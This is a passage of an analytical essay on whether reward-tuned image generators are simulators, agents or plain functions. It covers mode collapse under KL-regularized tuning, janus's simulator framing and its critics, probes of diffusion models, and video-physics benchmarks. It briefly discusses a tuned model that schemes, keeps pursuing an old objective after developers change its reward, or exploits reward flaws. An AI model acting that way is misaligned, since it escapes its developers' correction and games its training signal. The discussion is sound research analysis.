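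In a popular version of the same idea, rewarding a language model for helpful answers teaches it to play one character, the helpful assistant, whatever the prompt, but does not give it a wish to help. If the developers had rewarded it for claiming to be a film villain, it would claim that just as readily. In Bayesian terms, the reward is evidence about which character is speaking, and enough of it rules out all but one.

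This version explains the loss of variety without treating the network as an agent, but the resulting system could still be harmful, because the one remaining character may pursue goals. A simulator that never plays anyone else would be hard to distinguish from that character. Similarly, an image generator might always work as the same commercial photographer. The user would see this photographer only through pictures with similar lighting and finish.

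### When the optimum itself lacks variety

Hubinger and colleagues regard mode collapse as a warning sign for their hypothesis. They expect a properly conditioned predictor to keep its variety, so collapse suggests that tuned models differ from the theoretical optimum, perhaps in other ways too. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that under common settings the optimum itself has little variety, so even perfect training would cause collapse. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), adds that this holds regardless of the optimisation algorithm.

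Their main tool is the ratio between two outputs, a and b, in the tilted distribution. Z cancels, which leaves

p\*(a) / p\*(b) = [p(a) / p(b)]·exp[(r(a) − r(b)) / β]

A small difference in reward can therefore produce an enormous difference in frequency. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two outputs that are equally likely under the base model but differ in reward by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, the output with the higher reward becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

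The Bradley–Terry formula gives this ratio a more familiar meaning. If people prefer image A to image B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and exp(r(A) − r(B)) is 1.5. Tuning with β = 1 multiplies the base model's ratio of A to B by those odds. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the ratio by 1.5 to the tenth power, which is about 58. A mild preference among the raters can thus become near-exclusive use of one kind of picture, even if the reward model has measured that preference accurately. (Rescaling the scores has the same effect as changing β, so a value of β means little without the range of the rewards.)

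If r(a) equals r(b), however, the exponential is 1 and the optimum keeps the base model's ratio of a to b at every value of β. Suppose that one in thirty of the base model's fox images is a woodcut, the rest are photographs, and the reward model scores them all equally. At the optimum, one in thirty is still a woodcut, and weakening the penalty will not make woodcuts more common, however good they are. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of low variety because the optimum never promotes a rare good answer over a common one. But "collapse" is a strong word for it, because the optimum leaves the balance among good answers unchanged.

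*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to contradict them. It formally proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, provided that the base model gives every output some probability. The mathematics in the two papers agrees. The tilted distribution leaves every such output a probability above zero, but in the worked example at β = 0.1, only about 1 in 3,700 pictures is a snapshot. Someone who generated twenty pictures would almost certainly see no snapshots and would reasonably call the model collapsed.

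GX-Chen and colleagues first tested the formula on a toy model with 100 possible outputs. Two of them had high rewards, 0.75 and 1, and the base distribution favoured the first. The formula predicted that the model's preference would switch to the second at a β of about 0.132, and in the simulation it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. They then proposed a remedy called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. It selects the outputs whose scores pass a threshold and takes the one that the base model finds most likely as an anchor, z. Every other good output y then receives the reward

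r(z) + β·[log p(z) − log p(y)]

The second term gives rarer outputs a bonus that exactly cancels the base model's preference, so all the good outputs are equally likely in the new optimum. MARA does not need a separate measure of how different two outputs are.

In the first language-model experiment, Qwen2.5-3B had to generate a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted. With ordinary tuning, all but one of the runs ended with the model giving only one of the numbers. In most of those runs it was 1, which the base model already produced more often. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers almost equally often.

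The second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended user requests. GX-Chen and colleagues compared MARA with two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, and counted how many distinct ideas each model produced in ten answers. The average was 4.01 for the base model, 3.96 for GRPO, 3.88 for RLOO, and 4.14 and 4.62 for the two versions of MARA. On a second reward model, not used in training, the average scores were 1.17 for the base model, 1.32 for GRPO, 1.28 for RLOO, and 1.45 and 1.60 for MARA. These results support the remedy better than they support the diagnosis. The standard errors of the idea counts are about 0.25, so ordinary tuning caused no clear loss on that measure. Ordinary tuning lowered the average difference in meaning between answers from 0.220 to about 0.19, but MARA lowered it by about as much. The variety of word sequences rose under every method.

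The third experiment used chemical language models, which write molecules as strings of characters. Each run could score 10,000 molecules for qualities such as binding to a target protein and ease of synthesis. On one task, the standard method, REINVENT, found an average of 6,569 unique molecules that scored at least 0.80, and MARA found 6,834. At a threshold of 0.85, the averages were 1,614 and 1,796. On a harder task, REINVENT found 5,433 molecules and MARA 5,635 at the lower threshold, and 1,098 and 1,235 at the higher one. Only two of these four gains were statistically significant. In the first comparison, REINVENT scored higher on a broader measure of structural variety, 67 to 59, so MARA's additional molecules do not necessarily come from more families.

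The toy results match the formula closely, and on real tasks changing the target can shift variety modestly. None of these experiments involved an image generator.

### From the optimum to the trained network

The theorem describes where tuning would end if it fully succeeded, but the experiment with 1 and 2 suggests that real runs can miss that point. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimum keeps the base model's ratio between them. A run that produces only 1 has collapsed further than the optimum, unless the base model hardly ever produced 2. A run that settled on 2 would have reversed that ratio, because the base model produced 1 more often. Some of the collapse must therefore have come from the training process.

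*Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes one such cause, in which training reinforces the first high-reward solution it finds and stops exploring alternatives. Which solution dominates then depends partly on luck early in the run. This explanation doesn't require an agent either, but it weakens the claim that tuning "only reweights" by a known formula.

Reasoning models also show the gap. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes how training with automatically checked answers often makes a language model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many. An exact tilt could not cause this on the training problems. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers 0, tilting raises the probability of a right answer on every problem, and so the chance of at least one success in any number of attempts. Either training missed the optimum, or training on some problems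 changed the model's behaviour on others. The theorem treats each prompt separately and doesn't predict how a change will spread between prompts. This omission matters for image generators because a house style is a similarity across prompts.

Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account had not explained why average reward in earlier experiments rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The tilted distribution produces this pattern in a simple case. If the base model's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the average score by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain equals σ times the square root of twice the divergence. The match is only weak support for their account, since almost any small, smooth change to a model would show a similar relationship.

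Many runs use a very weak KL penalty or none at all. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only opposes it. Without a penalty, the optimum is to produce only the single best output, but developers stop training long before a model reaches that point. In an idealised form of training, where each output's probability can change independently, the log of the ratio between two outputs' probabilities changes at a constant rate equal to the difference in their rewards. After time t, the distribution is proportional to p(x)·exp(t·r(x)), which is the tilted distribution with β = 1/t. Stopping early can therefore have the same effect as a penalty, though real networks follow this path only approximately.

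Hubinger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from an experiment by other researchers. At the same distance from the base model, an explicit penalty gave a higher score than early stopping on the reward model used in training, but no improvement in true quality. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that the exact theorem holds for early stopping, though they suspect that the difference matters little in practice. *SAGE*, which concerns reasoning in language models, reports that the penalty can concentrate learning on solutions that already dominate, while removing it can lead models to exploit flaws in the reward.

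The derivation allows q to be any distribution, but tuning a diffusion model cannot change the random noise from which each rollout starts. Suppose the base model can produce only snapshots from half of all starting noise. A penalty on each denoising step then prevents those rollouts from becoming glossy portraits, however high the portraits score. The optimum contains more snapshots than the simple formula predicts, unless the sampler adds enough fresh randomness during denoising to erase the influence of the starting noise.

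### What a distribution leaves open

Even a perfect match with the formula would not show what kind of system produced the pictures, because any distribution q over outputs that the base model p can produce is a tilted version of p for the reward r(x) = β·log[q(x)/p(x)]. A scheming agent's pictures would fit the formula as well as a filter's. The reweighting view can be tested only when r is the score from the reward model that the developers used.

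Korbak and colleagues draw on a framework called control as inference, which represents intelligent decision-making as Bayesian inference about an agent, its preferences and its surroundings. In that framework, the tilted distribution can also describe a decision-maker who usually picks the better option but sometimes errs. So the fact that tuning has the form of a Bayesian update does not show that the tuned model lacks goals.

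The formula cannot create an output that had zero probability, but a neural generator gives some tiny probability to a vast range of pictures. "What the model already produced" therefore has to include pictures that the base model would never make in practice, and a factor of 10⁴³ could turn one of these into the usual result. A training run could get there gradually, as each round of tuning makes slightly stranger pictures common enough for the next round to reward. "Reweighting" describes the change well when the penalty is strong, but when the penalty is very weak, the word understates how different the tuned model can be, even though it is still mathematically correct.

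Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which tuning could turn a predictor into an agent. First, a model that predicts people must already represent how they pursue goals, and training might repurpose that representation to choose the model's own outputs. Second, the reward might specify a condition so complicated that training would more easily produce an agent with a simple goal that works out what will score well. A generator trained on still images has less to repurpose in the first way, because those images contain few records of people planning. The second way depends on how complicated the reward is, and a score for general appeal could be very complicated.

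They think a KL penalty makes the first route less likely, because the tuned model must still be able to do much of the original prediction task. They also say it is very hard to know which kind of system a given run has produced. The difference matters because developers can change a conditioned predictor's behaviour by choosing a reward that specifies another condition. An agent might keep pursuing its old objective under the new condition, even if both systems had produced the same pictures equally often on every training prompt.

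## The view that neither description fits an image generator

The agent view and the reweighting view differ on what reward tuning does, but on both, the base model is a simulator. On a third view, base and tuned image generators are both just functions that turn a prompt and some random noise into a picture, and neither simulates anything or pursues a goal. The published objections to the word "simulator" concern language models, so the case for image generators has to start from those objections.

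### The dispute over "simulator"

In January 2024, the critic who had raised the example of the scrambled code and the password left a long critical review under janus's post. To this reviewer, a simulator learns how a system changes from one moment to the next and applies that rule repeatedly until it reaches the moment it needs to predict. The reviewer doubted that GPT-4 works this way. When a text contains a hard question about arithmetic or geography, the model probably solves it by whatever means it has, without retracing the writer's thoughts. People do something similar when they imitate each other. An actor playing a historical figure may solve a problem with modern knowledge and then rework the solution into something the character could have thought of.

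The review relies on Yudkowsky's (2023) argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a person's words is harder than producing them. Anyone can make up four nonsense words, but a listener would have to know the speaker extraordinarily well to give the fourth a 20% probability after hearing the first three. Such a listener could also imitate the speaker, mistakes included, without being prone to those mistakes. Yudkowsky concludes that GPTs are predictors, not imitators or simulators. One commenter replied that the argument shows only that the training task is prediction, which leaves open what kind of network the task produces. The reply seems right, and it counts equally against inferring from the training task that the network is a simulator.

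Zack M. Davis defended janus's post while giving up most of the disputed word. Davis agreed that language models are predictors and probably do not step a simulation forward, and suggested the name "prediction objective" instead. Training, on this account, is curve fitting. Given inputs x and observed answers y, it adjusts the weights φ of a function f to reduce

−log P(y | f(x, φ))

For Davis, the surprising discovery was that fitting a curve to the whole internet copies intelligence from the data. The reviewer accepted the new name but replied that most of janus's sentences make no sense without the idea of stepping through time.

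Another commenter kept the word "simulation" but applied it to the act of sampling. On this reading, the text so far is the state of the simulated world, and GPT supplies the rule that leads from one state to the next. The commenter wrote that it would be a mistake to think that GPT represents the physical state of the Earth and works out what happens next. This reading does not cover how the network arrives at a token.

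The reviewer objected that nearly any system that feeds its output back into itself would then count, including AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, which plays out future positions before it moves. The commenter replied that nobody can give AlphaZero the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, and have it continue like him. Training on prediction preserves differences between players that training for high-scoring moves removes. This distinction is real, but it concerns the two systems' output and training, not whether either has a world inside it.

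Both readings of "simulator" can be applied to image generators. On the ambitious reading, the network models a scene, such as a room with a lamp and a camera, and computes where the light falls, as ray-tracing software does. On the modest reading, the partly generated image is the state, and the network supplies the rule for changing it. Few people would defend the ambitious reading on the basis of the training method alone, so an objection to calling image generators simulators has to refute the modest one.

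Yudkowsky's point about prediction also applies to pictures. Suppose the training data include a scanned puzzle page of a maze with the route drawn in pen. At some noise level, the thick walls are still visible but the thin pen line is not. The network's expected error is then lowest if it works out the route from the walls, even though the designer may have drawn the route first and built the walls around it. Retracing the designer's steps would not help with this task, which a real network may or may not manage.

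### Denoising steps are not moments in a scene

janus's own account of simulation has two parts. One is the aim of training, which is realism. The other is structure, for which janus borrows Wikipedia's definition of a simulation as "the imitation of the operation of a real-world process or system over time". An appendix on "quasi-simulators" then compares various systems with GPT on six properties. Three of its rows, turned into columns here, read as follows.

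| Property | GPT | GANs | Diffusion models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised (the data supply the training targets) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Converges to the simulation objective (training favours the data's true probabilities) | Yes | ? | ? |
| Generates rollouts (the model carries a process forward in time) | Yes | Blank | Blank |
| Differs from the things it simulates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stochastic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
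| Evidential (the input is partial evidence for an uncertain prediction) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In this table, "rollout" means carrying a process through time, which is narrower than completing a run of generation. A diffusion model completes runs, but janus did not credit it with rollout in this narrower sense.

janus does not explain the question mark for diffusion models. A possible reason appears in the documentation of the software library Artifex, which notes that autoregressive models optimise the likelihood of the data directly, while diffusion models optimise a substitute based on denoising. This gives the third view little help, because perfect denoising would reproduce the distribution of the data too. The question mark fits GANs better, since their generator learns from the data only indirectly.

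The steps in an image generator's rollout do not correspond to moments in the scene. In a rollout that produces a fox in snow, the tenth step and the fortieth concern the same instant. The number t measures how much of the noise has been removed, not time in the scene. The number of steps is also largely an engineering choice. The distilled version of Krea 2 needs far fewer steps than the base version, but it does not skip any events in the scene.

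An image generator's intermediate states also differ from a language model's. Half a story is a text that somebody might have written, and the training data contain many texts that begin in much the same way. A half-denoised picture of a fox is a blend of image and noise that exists because the training program makes such blends, not a picture that somebody might have taken.

A defender of "simulator" can answer that a diffusion model does learn a rule for getting from one state to the next. In an ideal model, the canvas at each step would be statistically indistinguishable from a real photograph mixed with the same amount of noise, so running the sampler simulates the noising process in reverse. This is correct, but developers invented that process to train the model, and it doesn't happen to photographs in the world. Simulating it therefore has no bearing on the things an image depicts,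 such as foxes or snow.

The contrast with text is only partial, because a language model generates text in reading order, which can differ from both the order of events and the order in which an author wrote. A novel can open with a funeral and go back to the dead man's childhood, and its author may have written the last chapter first. But much text, such as dialogue or a diary, does follow the order of events, so continuing it often means describing what happened next, whereas a still picture has no such order.

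The objection also applies to autoregressive image models. Artifex's *Generative Models* places these models, which generate an image token by token, at the opposite end of modern practice from diffusion models, which denoise it iteratively. Autoregressive models train on log loss, so their training objective is not in doubt. But the bottom row of patches in a picture doesn't show a later moment than the top row, and a designer could have chosen another order.

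*World Models and the Sparks of Little Robotics* (Bowman-Davis, 2024) mentions a version of the shooting game Counter-Strike that runs on a diffusion model. Such a system denoises one frame, then generates the next from the preceding frames and the player's input. Successive frames are moments in the game, although the denoising steps within each frame are still not. The objection therefore applies to still pictures, whatever kind of network makes them, and not to diffusion in general.

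The reviewer's point about the short-sighted training signal applies even more to diffusion models than to GPT. In a footnote, janus conceded an exception for GPT, where work at one token can help with later ones. There is no equivalent exception between denoising steps, because pretraining never traces a correction back through an earlier step. janus's premise about pretraining therefore holds for these generators, even if nobody calls them simulators.

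### A mapping from prompt and noise to picture

The case against calling an image generator an agent starts from its limited contact with the outside world during a run. It receives a prompt at the start and no further input, whereas a taxi driver who sees a closed road can take another route. It changes only its own canvas and stops when the picture is finished. Its weights then stay the same unless developers train it again, so a user's reaction to one picture has no effect on the next.

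A simpler description seems to cover all of this. In a lecture for physics students, Nachman (2023), in *17 Generative Modeling*, called a generator "nothing other than a function that maps random numbers to structure". Adding the prompt gives

x = G(c, z)

where c is the prompt, z is the initial noise and x is the finished picture. If the sampler adds no further randomness, c and z fix every intermediate canvas in advance. Someone could in principle replace the network with an immense table that lists a picture for every prompt and every sheet of noise, and no user would notice.

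Reward tuning replaces G with another function, G′. Each sheet of noise is as likely as before, but the picture it produces can change. For the prompt "fox", for example, one sheet in thirty might produce a woodcut under G, while nearly every sheet produces a glossy photograph under G′. Mode collapse on a prompt c means that G′(c, z) hardly changes as the noise z varies. A house style means that certain features, such as the lighting, hardly change even as c varies. Both effects can be measured, and neither definition involves a preference.

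The same language makes janus's GAN that hides hands seem much less dramatic. Training produced a function whose outputs seldom include visible hands. The generator makes each picture in a single pass, so it never detects an upcoming hand and changes course to avoid it.

Some samplers add fresh noise at every denoising step, so the claim that nothing new reaches the generator is not true of all samplers. The canvas then contains something that the prompt and the initial noise did not determine, and the network's next direction depends on it. This is a very limited kind of feedback. Even before reward tuning, a base model corrects its canvas the way a marble in a bowl rolls back after a push. A language model that draws a picture, examines it and revises it receives much richer feedback, so the argument does not automatically extend to that case.

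### What the plain description leaves out

janus's broader definition of "simulator", which covers models of pixels as well as text, depends on training and does not mention time. The objection from denoising is a good one against the structural part of janus's account, but leaves this definition untouched, and a base image model still meets it. Someone who dislikes the associations of "simulator" can use another word, but will still need a word for such a model.

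The exchange about Carlsen shows why. Pretraining a generator on pictures preserves the difference between a woodcut and a bad snapshot, much as training on chess records would preserve the difference between players. Tuning for reward is closer to AlphaZero's training for high-scoring moves. Calling the generator a function both before and after tuning is accurate, but it leaves out that the two phases push the generator in different directions. Davis's curve fitting similarly describes pretraining but not reward tuning, which supplies a score instead of an answer y to fit.

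"Simulator" can also help people predict what a base model will do. One commenter on the review defended it as a rule of thumb in which the user works out what real-world process most likely produced the prompt, then what that process would produce next. By this rule, a base image model given a caption such as "IMG_2041" should produce a casual phone snapshot. The reviewer answered that this merely restates the training task. That is fair, but a restatement can still be useful, and the formula G(c, z) alone would not lead anyone to expect a snapshot. The commenter applied the rule only to base models and agreed that it fails after tuning with human feedback, so even as a rule of thumb, "simulator" distinguishes the two phases.

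The argument against "agent" has a more basic problem, because every computer program can be described as a mapping from inputs to outputs. A chess program maps a position and a random seed to a move, but a person who knows only that it plays to win can still predict that it will save a threatened queen.

An agent also doesn't need observations after it starts. A route planner receives a map, a starting point and a destination, then prints a route. If the map marks a road as closed, the planner prints another route to the same place. It therefore finds other means when one is blocked, even though it receives no new information during the run. Whether a route planner counts as an agent is debatable, but the example shows that an obstacle can be part of the input. A prompt can likewise block an image generator's usual way to a high score, so the fact that the generator runs from prompt to picture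 without interruption doesn't settle whether it is an agent.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls this kind of mistake a confusion of levels. He argues that people predict their next piece of sense data on the same level that language models predict the next token, and that on levels where prediction is a poor description of people, it is a poor description of the models too. His point that a true low-level description does not exclude a higher-level one also applies to image generators. His comparison with people at higher levels is harder to extend to them, because something can have a low-level description without an interesting higher-level one, as a rock does.

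janus made a related point about agents, writing that anything can trivially be modelled as a maximiser of some quantity. Anything with an input and an output can just as trivially be modelled as a function. A description becomes informative when it lets someone predict a great deal from a little, and by that standard the bare mapping does badly. A table with an entry for every prompt and every sheet of noise is the thing that needs explaining. "Pictures in the proportions of the training data" is a short description of an ideal base model, and "the same pictures, shifted towards high scores" is a short description of a tuned one.

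The claim that the tuned model pursues a high score is worth adding only if it correctly predicts pictures that the shift does not. Formal measures of agency are attempts to make this comparison exact. Until someone finds such pictures, the third view is right that we should not call image generators agents, because the evidence is missing. A generator could be a function and still be an agent.

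## Whether an image generator has simulacra

On janus's account, any goals that appear in a base model's text belong to the simulacra, and the network itself has none. Simulacra are easy to identify in text. A character in a generated story answers questions, makes plans and revises them as the story goes on, and a user can interrupt at any point by typing a line of dialogue. janus compares such characters to living things, which obey the laws of physics but have aims that are not part of those laws.

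Simulacra are harder to identify in a picture. In a table of quasi-simulators, janus distinguishes a diffusion model from the things it simulates, but never identifies those things in the post. The plausible candidates are the person in the picture, the scene, the implied maker, and the sequence of partly denoised images. The entries in this table are inferences, though published experiments support some of those about persistence.

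| Candidate | Distinct from the generator? | Varies with the prompt? | Persists through generation? | Could carry a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depicted person | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the layout forms | Can display one but not act on it |
| Depicted scene | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the layout forms | No |
| Implied maker | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the style forms | Has tastes, but no plans that a picture could show |
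| Partly denoised images | Only as the material it works on | Yes | They change at every step | Only a goal of the generator's own |

### The person in the frame

A painted burglar reaching for a window latch shows a goal as clearly as a burglar in a story does. He is distinct from the generator, and a different prompt would replace him with a police officer. But nothing else in the picture depends on whether the window opens. In a story, the user can add a sentence saying the window is locked, and a competent language model may then have the burglar try the door. To see what the painted burglar does next, the user has to request another picture, and what he does there will depend largely on the new prompt.

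This does not disqualify him as a simulacrum, because janus also uses the word for things without goals, such as rocks. The problem is that the burglar does nothing after the frame.

### The scene and its geometry

If rocks count as simulacra, so does a whole scene. But "scene" could be only the viewer's word for patches of colour that usually occur together. A scene is a more interesting candidate if the network represents where things are and uses that representation to make the picture.

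Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for such a representation in Stable Diffusion v1, an open diffusion model trained without explicit depth information. They generated 1,000 images in 15 denoising steps each and kept 617 after removing unsuitable ones. A second network marked the most prominent object in each finished image, and a third estimated the relative distance of every pixel. Chen and colleagues then trained linear probes, which are weighted sums, to recover these labels from Stable Diffusion's internal activations.

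On the 371 test images, the probes' outlines of the main object had an average Dice score of 0.85 at the last step. (The Dice score measures overlap, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match.) Probes on a version of the network with random weights scored 0.30 at best. The average depth error was 0.47, compared with 0.95 at best for the random network. A probe could outline the main object as early as the second step and recover the layout of a hotel room by the fifth. The network that had supplied the depth labels could not find the room's layout in the noisy image until step 11.

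A probe can show that information is present, but not that the generator uses it. To test whether it does, Chen and colleagues shifted an object's outline to a new position, adjusted the activations during the first five steps until the probe returned the shifted outline, then let generation finish with the same prompt and starting noise. The object in the finished picture matched the new outline with a median Dice score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for a null baseline. A similar edit to the depth map left a median error of 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the baseline. The representation therefore affects the picture, but controls it only loosely.

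Later work traced the layout back even further. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied Stable Diffusion v1.4 with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many separate features, each ideally matching a recognisable concept. For 5,000 new prompts, they used these features to predict where each noun in the prompt would appear in the picture. At the first of 50 steps, the predicted and actual regions had a mean overlap (shared area divided by combined area) of about 0.26. The prediction is rough, but at that stage the model's own estimate of the finished picture contains nothing recognisable. Accuracy had levelled off by the middle of the run.

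Their edits support the same timetable. When they amplified the features for "dog" in one quarter of the canvas early in the run and suppressed them elsewhere, the dog appeared in that quarter. The same kind of edit halfway through did not move any objects. In one case, it turned a teacup into a book while the original large book stayed in place.

A full model of a scene would include a viewpoint as well as depth and layout. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, rendered pairs of spheres on a checkered floor and moved the camera around them. The renderer kept the centres of both spheres at the same two pixels, so their positions did not reveal the viewing direction. Ding then tried to recover that direction from the activations of eight pretrained networks, four of them diffusion image generators.

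On familiar camera paths, linear readouts were accurate to within 7° for every network. But a small decoder that received only measurements of the visible spheres and shadows did equally well, so this result alone proves little. At camera positions outside the range that Ding had used to fit the decoders, the measurement-based decoder's error rose to 63°, where guessing would give 90°. The linear readouts' error stayed at about 8° or below for seven of the eight networks and reached 22° for the eighth, the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.

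In one of the generators, PixArt-α, the viewing direction corresponded to a two-dimensional plane in one layer's activations. Removing the variation in that plane raised the decoding error at the next layer from 7° to 37°, so later layers receive much of their information about direction through it. Yet Ding could not turn the camera by editing the plane during generation. Edits meant to rotate the view by 90° or 180° moved it by at most 7° and instead changed the spheres' material, the shadows and the floor texture. This test used only the eight renders that the method could first reproduce faithfully. With scanned household objects in place of spheres, no single plane worked across all the scenes.

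Ray-tracing software has one camera setting, and every pixel depends on it. PixArt-α seems to have no such setting, or at least none that Ding's edits changed. The ambitious reading of "simulator" therefore has only partial support. These generators represent and use layout and depth, but nobody has shown that they render the picture from one complete internal scene.

*LINA* (2025) suggests a possible reason, which is that physical influence runs from cause to effect, whereas a diffusion model denoises every element of the image at the same time. In one of its examples, a model given the prompt "a water drop in the space station" drew a water surface that does not fit microgravity.

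Even so, the scene passes the first three tests in the table but fails the fourth, because a room has no goals. If scenes are the simulacra of image generators, the simulator vocabulary carries over to pictures but loses most of its usefulness in arguments about agents.

### The implied maker

Most pictures also suggest who made them. janus notes that a generated story has a virtual author as well as characters, and that the author's intentions can differ from theirs. janus's post does not extend this idea to photographers and illustrators, so applying it to them is an inference.

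The maker explains why certain visual features occur together, so it is more than a list of them. The caption "IMG_2041" implies a phone snapshot, which might have harsh flash, a tilted horizon and clutter at the edge of the frame. The caption mentions none of these, but a person in a hurry tends to produce all of them. A caption written like a museum catalogue entry would imply a different maker. Because the maker varies with the prompt, it is distinct from the generator, which can produce images in many styles.

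Tinaz and colleagues took a feature in an image generator that responds to cartoons and amplified it across the whole image. Early in generation, this rearranged the composition without making it a cartoon. In the middle, it gave the picture a cartoon look and left the objects in place, and a stronger edit gave a stronger look. Near the end, it changed only minor textures. Style can therefore be adjusted separately from layout, and it settles later.

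This does not show that the network contains a cartoonist. The feature may represent only the look of cartoons, not the people who draw them. A photographer also chooses where to stand and what to leave out, and the network determines those aspects of the image earlier in the run. The "maker" may be a convenient name for several tendencies that the network learned separately.

The hardest of the four tests is whether a maker could have a goal. Real photographers plan, for example by climbing a hill before dawn to wait for the sun, but the photograph records only the result, and a generator can produce that result without reproducing the steps that led to it. Only taste remains visible, such as a liking for low light or empty foregrounds.

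Hubinger and colleagues suggested a possible exception, in which a predictor tuned for beauty might predict pictures by someone who wants the raters' approval and so has a goal. But no one could tell from a single picture whether its maker wanted to please the raters or happened to share their taste.

### The partly denoised images

The sequence of partly denoised images is the only candidate that is a process, so it most closely matches the modest reading of "simulator". The order of the changes can look like a painter's, with composition first, then style, then texture.

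But denoising steps are not moments in the scene, so the changes from one step to the next do not happen to anything in the picture. And no one can question a half-formed canvas the way they can question a character. If a user painted over the fox and it reappeared in later steps, the network would have restored it.

Any aim behind a sequence of canvases would have to belong to the generator, so calling the sequence a simulacrum undermines the distinction that makes the term useful. The sequence is a poor candidate for a simulacrum, though it is a good place to look for evidence of an agent.

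### Comics

A comic can show a character at several points in time. The character can ask for a loan in the first panel, be refused in the second and ask someone else in the third. This is a small example of finding another means to a goal when one is blocked, and the goal belongs to the character, as it would in text.

The way the generator draws the page still matters. A diffusion model denoises all the panels together, so the request and the refusal can shape each other equally. An autoregressive model that fills the grid from the top works more like a text model, because it finishes the first row of panels before starting the next. With either model, the user can intervene in the story only by requesting the panels separately or editing the page.

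A simple test would be to keep the first two panels of a comic, change one line of dialogue and have the model redraw the rest. If the character's later actions changed to suit the new line, the comic would contain something much like a textual simulacrum. No published study seems to have tried this.

Image generators can still get lettering wrong. In June 2026, Willison (2026) posted a cartoon of a woodland festival by one of Google's Nano Banana image models, in which one banner read "FOREE'S FESTIVAL" and another read "FOREST FIVAL". This is a single anecdote, but it suggests why a long conversation between drawn characters might go wrong for reasons unrelated to the characters. The comics that GPT-4o drew about itself are a different case because a reward-trained language model drew them.

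### Video models as simulators

Video goes further than comics because successive frames show successive moments. A person in a generated video can walk to a door, find it locked and go round to the window. Developers describe video models as "world simulators", which suggests they carry a scene forward by something like physical law. Several recent benchmarks test that claim.

In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated motion responds to the physical conditions in the prompt. They gave ten models a starting frame and a prompt that specified gravity, friction or initial speed. The scenes came from 20 everyday interactions, such as a sliding book that may tip a can onto a shelf. To measure gravity in a generated video, they simulated the same scene in physics software under many values of gravity and found the value whose motion best matched the video.

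They had to hold friction fixed while doing this. An object sliding on a level surface has acceleration

a = −μg

where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is gravity. A friction of 0.3 with Earth's gravity of 9.8 m/s² produces the same slowing as a friction of 0.6 with half that gravity, so the motion alone cannot separate the two. On physically correct videos, the method recovered gravity with an error of 3.6%.

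Gravity in the generated videos barely depended on the gravity requested in the prompts. Within scenes, the rank correlation between requested and recovered gravity ranged from −0.13 to +0.16 across the ten models, compared with +0.77 for correct videos. MiniMax-H3 had the lowest gravity error of the ten, but when prompted for the Moon's gravity (about 1.6 m/s²), it produced motion that fitted 11.8 m/s².

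Li and colleagues also used pairs of prompts in which a small change should reverse the outcome. For example, a slow-moving book leaves a can on the table, while a faster one tips it over. The best model showed the correct outcome for both prompts in 42% of the pairs that could be judged, even though the prompts described the outcome.

One could object that a simulator in janus's sense has to match its data, and nearly all video comes from Earth. A model that defaults to Earth's gravity may therefore be imitating its data quite well. The objection has some force, but a good predictor should still use the information in its prompt, and a caption that specifies the Moon's gravity is strong evidence about how things will fall. The objection also doesn't cover the order of events. In correct videos, objects started moving in the right order 99% of the time. Nine of the models managed between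 1% and 28%, and MiniMax-H3 managed 54%. (Objects that failed to move at all counted as errors, so part of this is stillness.)

A video's visual quality doesn't show whether its physics is correct. Repeating the first frame scored better than every model on three standard measures of similarity to the correct video. The physical errors seem to come partly from the training data, since further training on 72,000 simulated videos reduced errors in gravity, friction and speed, even for kinds of interaction that the training left out.

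Other tests give broadly similar results. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) gave eight video models 40 controlled tasks in areas such as mechanics, optics and fluids, and found a gap between looking coherent over time and passing explicit physical tests. Du, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Physion-Eval*, had experts examine videos from five models in scenarios where physics mattered, and the experts found at least one physical glitch in 83.3% of the videos with an outside view and 93.5% of those with a first-person view. This standard is strict, because one glitch anywhere is enough for a video to be counted.

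Video models do better on geometry. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) used shallow readouts to estimate 3D properties from the features of video models. They found that leading generators encoded the 3D structure of objects and scenes well despite having received no 3D data, sometimes better than large models built for 3D tasks. A generator can therefore represent the shape of a scene well and still get the motion of objects in it wrong.

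Whether a person in a video is a simulacrum depends on whether they keep pursuing something when circumstances change, and none of these benchmarks measures that. Physical errors don't rule it out, just as a character in a story can get the arithmetic wrong and remain a character. Many video models denoise all the frames of a clip together, so the last frame can influence the first, as in a comic. A model that generates each frame from the earlier ones, like the Counter-Strike system, is closer to how text is generated.

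### A selected style and a selected character

For still pictures, the implied maker is probably the best of the four candidates, because it comes closest to having preferences without being the generator itself. If so, there is a fairly direct parallel with how developers make chatbots. According to *preface to simulacra and simulators*, which introduces a collection of janus's posts, developers train a base model, prompt it to simulate an assistant, and then reward it until the assistant persona becomes the model's default identity.

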